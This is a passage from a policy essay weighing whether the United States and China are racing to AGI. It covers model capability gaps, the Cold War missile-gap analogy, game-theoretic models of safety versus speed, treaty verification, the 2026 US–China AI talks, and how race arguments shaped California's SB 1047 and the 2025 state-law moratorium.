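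### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI models compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is used as a rough proxy because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), in which an AI researcher compares models on an index designed to measure progress over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

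Two other groups publish estimates regularly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that group's work on the subject, including the cyber security comparison by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking abilities itself, and gives its results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

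| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber security, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber security, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

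Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests. Open-weight models do relatively well on general indexes and worse on hacking and on interpreting photographs. The choice of test matters even within one subject. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8–10 months on private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident.

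The size of the gap also depends on which dates are used. Raschka's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. It will keep growing until somebody releases one, and then suddenly shrink. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That date is better for comparing countries, since it shows when a Chinese company had a working product, and it would make the gap 52 days. Willison also quotes a different index, on which Kimi scored 55 at its launch. Three leading American models, including Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, was ahead.

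All of these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. American companies have far more computing power, so they probably have more unreleased progress. A comparison of open and closed models also misses any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private, and it can hide differences within a country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

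Chinese models seem to be several months behind American ones, perhaps two or three months on general tests and more than half a year on some specialised ones. The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Epoch AI put it at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI did find that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

Whether a small gap suggests that Chinese companies could take the lead depends on how they keep it small. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models. A company that depended on distillation could follow closely for years and never take the lead. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious, but thinks they cannot fully explain Chinese laboratories'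 results, because those laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

### Adoption and the armed forces

The contest to spread AI through the economy is real. Sacks's idea of winning and China's AI+ Initiative are both about adoption. The measures of who is ahead would be downloads, paying customers, machines in factories and, ultimately, productivity.

By these measures each country leads in something. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies earn far more from their models. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy,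 Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares economic victory in AI to securing oil, and military victory to building nuclear weapons. The comparison helps explain why adoption is poor evidence for the AGI version of the race argument. A country that comes second in using electricity or oil is poorer than it might have been, but it can keep catching up.

Armed forces are harder to study because they hide what they have. Signs of a military race would include spending that rises in response to the other side, exercises and purchases built around AI, and decisions handed over to machines to save time. There is some evidence of this, including the Pentagon's growing AI budgets and the Chinese army's hopes of leapfrogging American forces. Chan told Congress that Chinese military and security agencies "have long sought" to use AI for both attack and defence. This is enough to call it an arms competition,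 but the drones, targeting systems and cyber weapons involved do not require AGI, and military leaders can want them without having a view on superintelligence.

### Is the race between states a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the first premise in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China has not been trying to win this one. The stronger versions of the race story do not match how people in China describe their own AI development. In his view, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

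He does not rule out AGI, and he finds it plausible that AI will at some point be able to preserve and extend its owner's lead indefinitely. He worries partly that officials will disagree about whether that point is near. Some will want to win because they expect lasting dominance. Others will think this is fantasy but support many of the same policies to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

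Critics of this view can reply that public documents may conceal what a government intends. Abiri, who opposes the race argument, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its aims from public messages and rule changes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". A secret programme is possible, but it would be difficult to hide completely because it would need large numbers of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and many of the researchers who now publish and change jobs openly. Still, outsiders might notice a large data centre without learning what it was for.

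Another reply is that China may start racing later, even if it is not racing now. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, and his colleagues have published a detailed scenario in which the two countries race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who deny that a race is under way, mention it as a prediction. I find this the more serious objection. China has companies that want AGI, models only months behind American ones, a crash programme for chips and, since November, a party journal that discusses intelligence explosions. The government could fairly quickly decide to race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about what it wanted up to the spring of 2026 cannot rule that out.

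American talk of a race might also help to bring about such a decision. Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published an anthology whose contributors include the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman and the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think that whether the race framing is accurate matters less than that it could be self-fulfilling. American leaders would announce a race and restrict Chinese access to technology, Chinese leaders would conclude that they were in danger and speed up, and Americans would take this as proof that they had been right. Rhodium Group, a research firm, already sees a "snowball effect" between American controls and Chinese responses.

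There is some evidence for this. Chan says American restrictions gave China's chip programme much of its urgency. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the new American AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But the chip programme is not about AGI, and the complaint is a single remark that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America passed on to Liu. Americans have also talked loudly of a race since 2017, and China's government still had no visible AGI project nine years later, which weakens the case for blaming that story. If China starts one in 2027, both sides will claim to have predicted it. The timing and the internal arguments in Beijing might show who was right, but they may not become public for decades.

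On the available evidence, some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, but the Chinese state probably is not. It is uncertain whether the state will start soon, and I would not want to base a policy on either answer.

### The missile gap

Critics of the race story often compare it to the "missile gap", the belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles. In October 1957 the Soviets used a rocket of this kind to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a missile attack. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

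| American intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958, looking ahead | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in service (the Air Force thought about 120, the Army and Navy only a few) |
| September 1961, with new satellite photographs | 10–25 launchers |
| Number actually in service in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 missile forecast was based on what Soviet industry could produce if the leadership wanted it to, but the leadership had decided to wait for a better missile. People make a similar mistake when they treat China's talent, data centres and good models as proof that its government is trying to reach AGI.

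Self-interest also played a part. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likens the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated a foreign threat. However, the Army and Navy had an interest in a low estimate because they were competing with the Air Force for money, and their estimate was right. The services' interests were therefore not enough to work out how many missiles there were.

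The missile gap comparison fails in other respects. Khrushchev was trying to build long-range missiles, and the Americans were wrong about how many he had. Anyone can download Kimi and test it, but nobody outside China's leadership can establish whether China is aiming for AGI. Satellites settled the missile question in 1961 because launchers are large enough to photograph and count. Photographs can't show a government's intentions, and AI capabilities are hard to count or even to measure well. Americans in 1960 also feared that they were already behind, whereas almost everyone now agrees that the United States is ahead and argues about how long this will last.

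Later events give some support to both sides. The Kennedy administration learned within months that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but it kept building and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, how much was a response to the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, and how much would have happened anyway.

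## If a rival is racing, should a country regulate less?

Even if the Chinese government did decide to race to AGI, the case for lighter rules in the United States would depend on what the winner could do with its lead, how much safety rules would shorten that lead, and whether the time saved would be worth the added danger.

### Can a lead become permanent?

To gain a decisive strategic advantage from reaching AGI first, a country would also have to turn its better AI into military or economic power and use that power to stop its rival from catching up, all before the rival could copy the technology or strike back.

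It is easiest to imagine a small lead becoming decisive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Some analysts worry that a country this far ahead could find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

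Theft and imitation would shorten any lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, partly because the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting advantage. An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb because the thief only has to copy a file. Running the stolen model still takes a lot of chips, though.

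A recent American lead in hacking suggests how much a few months matter. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match it within six to 18 months, and thinks OpenAI may have done so by June. For a while American companies had a hacking tool that China lacked, but they used it largely to repair software, and there is no public sign that it changed the balance of power.

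Better AI also takes time to put to use. New weapons need factories, contracts and trained soldiers, even if AI designs them quickly. A rival that expects to lose for good may act before then. Ferguson fears that China will try to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. American AI companies depend on TSMC, so a crisis over Taiwan could end the American lead.

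*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses less certainty that fear of falling behind would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

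A permanent advantage is therefore possible, but it is most plausible if progress is extremely fast and the leader uses its lead early and aggressively. Researchers would then have the least time to check whether each new system was safe. Anyone who expects AI to give the leader such an advantage has a strong reason to worry about losing control of the AI systems.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

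*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this trade-off with a simple model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

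Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6, and the rival has a capability of 0.4 and a safety level of 0. Each side's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the rival scores 0.4 and the leader wins only if its safety level is below 0.2. Even with a safety level just under 0.2, the leader would face about an 80% chance of disaster after winning.

| Situation | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
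|---|---|---|
| Capabilities 0.6 and 0.4, rival spends nothing on safety | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader's capability rises to 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Capabilities 0.6 and 0.4, rival keeps to a safety level of 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Capabilities 0.6 and 0.4, both keep to complete safety | 1 | 0% |

The first row partly supports the race argument. If the leader's government imposed a safety level of 0.3 only on its own side, the rival would win with no precautions and disaster would be certain. But a rule that required 0.1 would not change who wins, and abolishing it would only make a disaster more likely. The leader should use its lead to take more precautions, up to the point where it would lose.

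The other rows show why the model supports both widening a lead and agreeing on limits. With a wider lead, the leader can give up more of its score for safety and still win. A limit that binds both sides lowers both scores equally, so the leader still wins and the world is safer. In this model, the leader therefore loses nothing by signing an agreement if it can trust its rival to keep it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider how much each team would mind losing, which they call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4.

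The second figure is higher because a less hostile rival has less reason to reduce safety. To beat a leader with a safety level of 0.4, the rival would have to cut its own to below 0.2, which leaves at most a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that it values half as much as its own. That is worth 0.2 to the rival, so it gains nothing by racing.

Attempts to widen a lead can therefore backfire. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Better information can also increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% when both teams know each other's capability and their own. It is 50% when neither knows even its own, because neither can tell that a small cut in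 safety would put it ahead. The number of teams matters too. With five that know each other's capabilities, the risk is 83%.

The model is simplified in several ways. Capabilities never change, so nobody can steal a model or catch up. Each unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit, whereas some real precautions sacrifice little capability and some bad rules waste time without making anything safer. Teams cannot share safety research. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model also harms everyone equally. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a race in which the danger falls only on developers who ignore safety procedures. That assumption doesn't fit a superintelligence, because a careful developer can't protect itself from a rival that loses control of one.

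### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The main alternative model is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the one who stays behind gets nothing. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if the other will.

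The danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma in the table below uses the payoffs from *Against racing to AGI*. In the stag hunt, if either country races, there is an assumed 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0, which halves their expected payoffs.

| What happens | One's own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | One's own payoff in the stag hunt |
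|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own side races | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, the game changes once the chance of disaster exceeds 25%, because racing alone is then worth less than the 3 that each side gets when both hold back. If a disaster were much worse than defeat, say –10 instead of 0, the game would change at a risk of just over 7%. Disagreements about the game are therefore often about how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

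A country in the stag hunt should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the rival is certain to race, racing is better in both games, since it scores 2 in one and 1 in the other, while holding back scores 0. This is the strongest formal point in favour of the race argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is, because each player suffers from it whoever causes it.

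However, this holds only if a second racer does not make a disaster more likely. Suppose a disaster has a payoff of –10 and the rival racing alone creates a 20% risk of one. Staying out is then worth –2. If joining the race raises the risk to 40%, joining is worth –2.8, so staying out is better even though the rival is racing. If the risk stays at 20%, joining is worth –0.4, so racing is better. The choice therefore depends as much on whether an extra racer adds to the danger as on whether the rival is racing.

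The size of the winner's advantage also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 minus the winner's advantage. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, and one that accepts a moratorium has 1. If the winner's advantage is only 0.1, a country that was sure to come second under a moratorium would get 0.9. Breaking the moratorium would bring it at most 0.85 on average, if a disaster is worth nothing. If the winner's advantage is 0.5, the same country would do better by racing. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on the belief that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

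Competition between companies has a similar structure, but a government can change it without a treaty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk they create. Without a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With such a rule, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The more useful finding is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Most leading laboratories are American, so the US government could impose a common rule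 on much of the race by itself, though Chinese competitors would remain free to go faster.

### The case against trading safety for speed

Abiri accepts that AI creates real security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. He argues that leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those percentages compare scores, so they do not show how many months ahead the leader is, and the gap has not kept closing steadily since. Even so, a lead of a few months is too short to justify giving up permanent safeguards, unless those months turn out to be decisive.

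Abiri's claim that good rules speed up innovation is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But an AI laboratory can lose its lead in weeks, while car makers and chemical companies compete over years. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD but leaves out the large subsidies both received.

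His best argument is that deregulation would itself weaken security. He expects it to make cyberattacks and propaganda easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to leave governments with AGI they cannot control. Some of the rules he defends, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, protect a country no matter who built the model and hardly slow AI developers. But the rapid spread of AI is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable open-weight model a few months later, a rule that binds only American developers will delay some kinds of misuse by only those few months.

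*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, focuses on what could go wrong even for a country that races well. Its authors are Matthew Rendall and the two philosophers who wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent. The first risk is that the United States could lose. The second is war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker country might let machines control its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI capabilities are also hard to count, so both sides might expect to win. The third risk is that people lose control of AI, because racing leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

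Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the third risk is a reason to race. A country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety when AI became dangerous, and then negotiate from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports his view that a lead is valuable. Rendall and his co-authors reply that China might not wait for the United States to reach superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead for safety. This last objection is hard to answer without rules, because several American companies would still be competing with one another and each would have a reason to keep racing.

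Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the danger using a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He distinguishes the most capable AI a developer could handle safely from the most capable AI it has built. AI stays safe as long as the first is more capable than the second. Racing may give safety researchers better systems to study, but it also gives them less time with each one, and much safety research is of little use to a developer that can't stop when it finds a problem.

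The Triple Risk paper mainly lists dangers and does not estimate how likely they are, so it makes a stronger case that racing could be disastrous than that racing is worse than coming second to an authoritarian government. One of its proposals, that countries share what they learn about safety with their rivals, does not depend on that comparison, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The paper compares this to the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could share safety information without trusting its rival or slowing down.

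### How many months would a rule cost?

People who argue that regulation hands victory to China rarely estimate how much it would delay American developers. American models lead by perhaps two or three months on general tests, so a useful estimate would compare the delay a rule would cause with a lead of about that size.

Some rules would require money and staff time but would hardly slow a company down. A company can publish a safety plan or report a serious incident while its research continues. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Even if the review were compulsory and companies couldn't use the time for their own tests, each model would reach the public only a month later. These delays would not accumulate, because researchers could work on the next model during the review. A laboratory's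 position in a race to AGI also depends more on what it has built than on what it has released. Later release might even protect a lead, since rivals cannot train on a model's answers until they have access to it.

Rules that slow research set a developer back further because the delays accumulate. If a rule made research 10% slower, a developer would lose 1.2 months of progress each year. A three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years if the rival kept its pace. However, the rival would also slow down if it had been keeping up by copying the leader.

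Large restrictions could delay a laboratory less than one might expect. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of computing power it uses for research takes 22 months to finish instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing and because doubling computing power does not double the speed of research. But four months is still longer than the current lead on general tests.

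The strongest reply is that the costs of complying with many small rules add up. Ferguson cites a count of around 370 AI-related measures in state legislatures in 2026. Most bills never become law, but a company may still have to follow different rules in many states, and engineers documenting a model could be improving it instead. This is a good reason to prefer one clear national rule to dozens of inconsistent ones, but it has little bearing on how strict that rule should be.

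The answer therefore depends on the rule. A racing rival is a good reason to avoid a long unilateral pause and to remove requirements that take time without protecting anyone, but a poor reason to abolish incident reports, security standards against theft or a month of testing. Security standards could even help preserve the country's lead.

### Would China cheat, and could anyone tell?

Binding limits on both countries would be safer than racing or one-sided restraint, if both complied. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, are certain that China would cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. In their view, inspectors could not catch the cheating,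 because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns.

The two countries do enforce the law differently, and this makes any agreement riskier for the United States. The claim about verification is less convincing. Inspectors could not easily tell what a model is for, but an agreement might instead limit how much computing power goes into training. That would require governments to know where large numbers of advanced chips are. Dodge and Hochberg recommend strict export controls, which require much of the same knowledge. They also describe how badly the current controls work, including a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly lied about where servers with restricted chips were going. If nobody can keep track of chips, strict export controls will be hard to enforce too. Still, a treaty would probably require China to admit inspectors, which export controls do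 not.

According to a note at the end, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section on the state of AI, which contains the argument about verification. The argument includes few details about what inspectors could measure, though Claude's authorship does not make it wrong.

Both sides can cite history. Dodge and Hochberg mention Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record, mostly without details. The clearest Soviet example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did have inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty and withdrew in 2019.

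China's record is also mixed. It bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 under a trade deal with the first Trump administration. In 2018 scientists noticed that somebody was again releasing CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. Outsiders could detect that violation by sampling the air in other countries. No equivalent test exists for AI, though large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity.

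Verification would not need to be perfect, because in the stag hunt above, a country needs only to think that its rival is more likely than not to comply. A country that is ahead also doesn't need to detect all cheating immediately. If it has a three-month lead and would notice a violation within a month, it can start racing again before its rival overtakes it. Better algorithms are a more lasting problem, because a secret project becomes easier to hide as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that widely available hardware may eventually be enough to build a superintelligence. Limits on computing power might therefore provide safety for years, but not permanently.

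Ferguson looks at China's weaker position and reaches the opposite conclusion to Dodge and Hochberg. The Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson argues that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American attack on its computer systems. All three writers expect China to ask for talks, but Ferguson disagrees with the other two about whether it would accept checks on its own data centres. The United States could find out by proposing such checks.

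### The US–China talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The United States could gain this insight even if it did not trust China at all.

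Xi Jinping visited Washington in September and, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China uses "AI". Neither statement mentions limits on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

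Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

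These contacts show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it. They are weak evidence that the governments could agree to slow down, because neither has given up anything or offered to let the other check its behaviour. An incident channel could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not slow development. In a stag hunt, talking can help two countries coordinate on the outcome they both prefer, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still have a reason to break its promise.

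Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. That August, the two countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They did not limit how many long-range missiles they had until 1972, when both had satellites that could count the launchers.

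## Has the race argument changed laws and public opinion?

American politicians bring up China in almost every debate about AI law, but they draw different conclusions from it. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Less than two months later, Cantwell helped defeat Cruz's attempt to suspend state AI laws.

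The race argument has changed a law only if the law would have been different without it. Public statements are weak evidence of this, because politicians often choose a justification after they have made a decision. Better evidence would be private messages in which officials weighed the argument, an official who changed sides after hearing it when nothing else had changed, or two similar bills that had different outcomes because opponents raised China against only one of them. Little evidence of this kind has come out about American AI policy, so the argument's influence has to be judged from the timing and details of each decision and the other reasons people had for it.

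### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed safety rules for developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. His bill, SB 1047, would have required them to take steps to stop their models from contributing to catastrophes such as biological attacks. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

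The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against the bill, claiming it would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm also wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. OpenAI (2024) told him that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over "countries like China". OpenAI objected mainly to regulation by a state, and in the same letter it supported President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. Fortune (2024) reported other complaints, unrelated to China, about vague wording, harm to start-ups, and liability for what customers did with a model.

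After hearing these arguments, the legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and so rejected OpenAI's main argument.

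Supporters of the bill did not believe the stated reasons for the veto. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gives their side, points out that hardly anyone in the debate had wanted tougher rules for small models. It suggests that Newsom owed favours to investors such as Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, gave KQED a more charitable explanation. Officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard many warnings from the industry and decided that a veto was safer.

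The lead Newsom worried about losing was California's. "I want to maintain our dominance," he told a technology conference about two weeks before the veto, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). OpenAI had warned him that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, which would hurt California even if they all stayed in the United States. Newsom also said that with a bill like this, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". Someone on one of those calls may have persuaded him with an argument about China. But the public record fits a governor protecting his state's largest industry, with help from that industry's donors and from members of Congress in his own party.

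### The end of Biden's order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (Trump, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

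Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order even if China had no AI industry. He began promising to repeal it soon after Biden signed it, long before anyone in Washington was talking about DeepSeek, and the new order does not name China. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" (Fortune, 2024). The new order continued that complaint by demanding AI without "ideological bias", which Fortune (2025) connected to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders in the same document that revoked this one.

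### The moratorium on state laws

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 is a better test because, as Sentinel Colorado reported, its supporters relied heavily on arguments about competition with China. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and few of them doubted that the rivalry was real.

Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, combined the argument with financial incentives and concessions. He first tried to require states to comply with the moratorium to receive their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. When the Senate's parliamentarian asked him to rewrite that condition, he offered access to a new $500 million fund instead, according to StateScoop. He then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, who thought the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Their compromise would have cut the ban to five years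 and exempted some of those laws, according to Inside Privacy.

Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. According to Axios (2025), the Republican senators who opposed the moratorium valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. Cruz blamed people and groups who "hated the moratorium", including China, but PBS noted that he left out the Republican state officials.

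The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once its defeat was clear, and a weaker version had come close to surviving. Still, the race argument failed with an unusually sympathetic audience. Senators who accepted it did not think it outweighed state laws protecting children, or in Blackburn's case musicians, from harms their voters could already see.

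### The Action Plan and the December order

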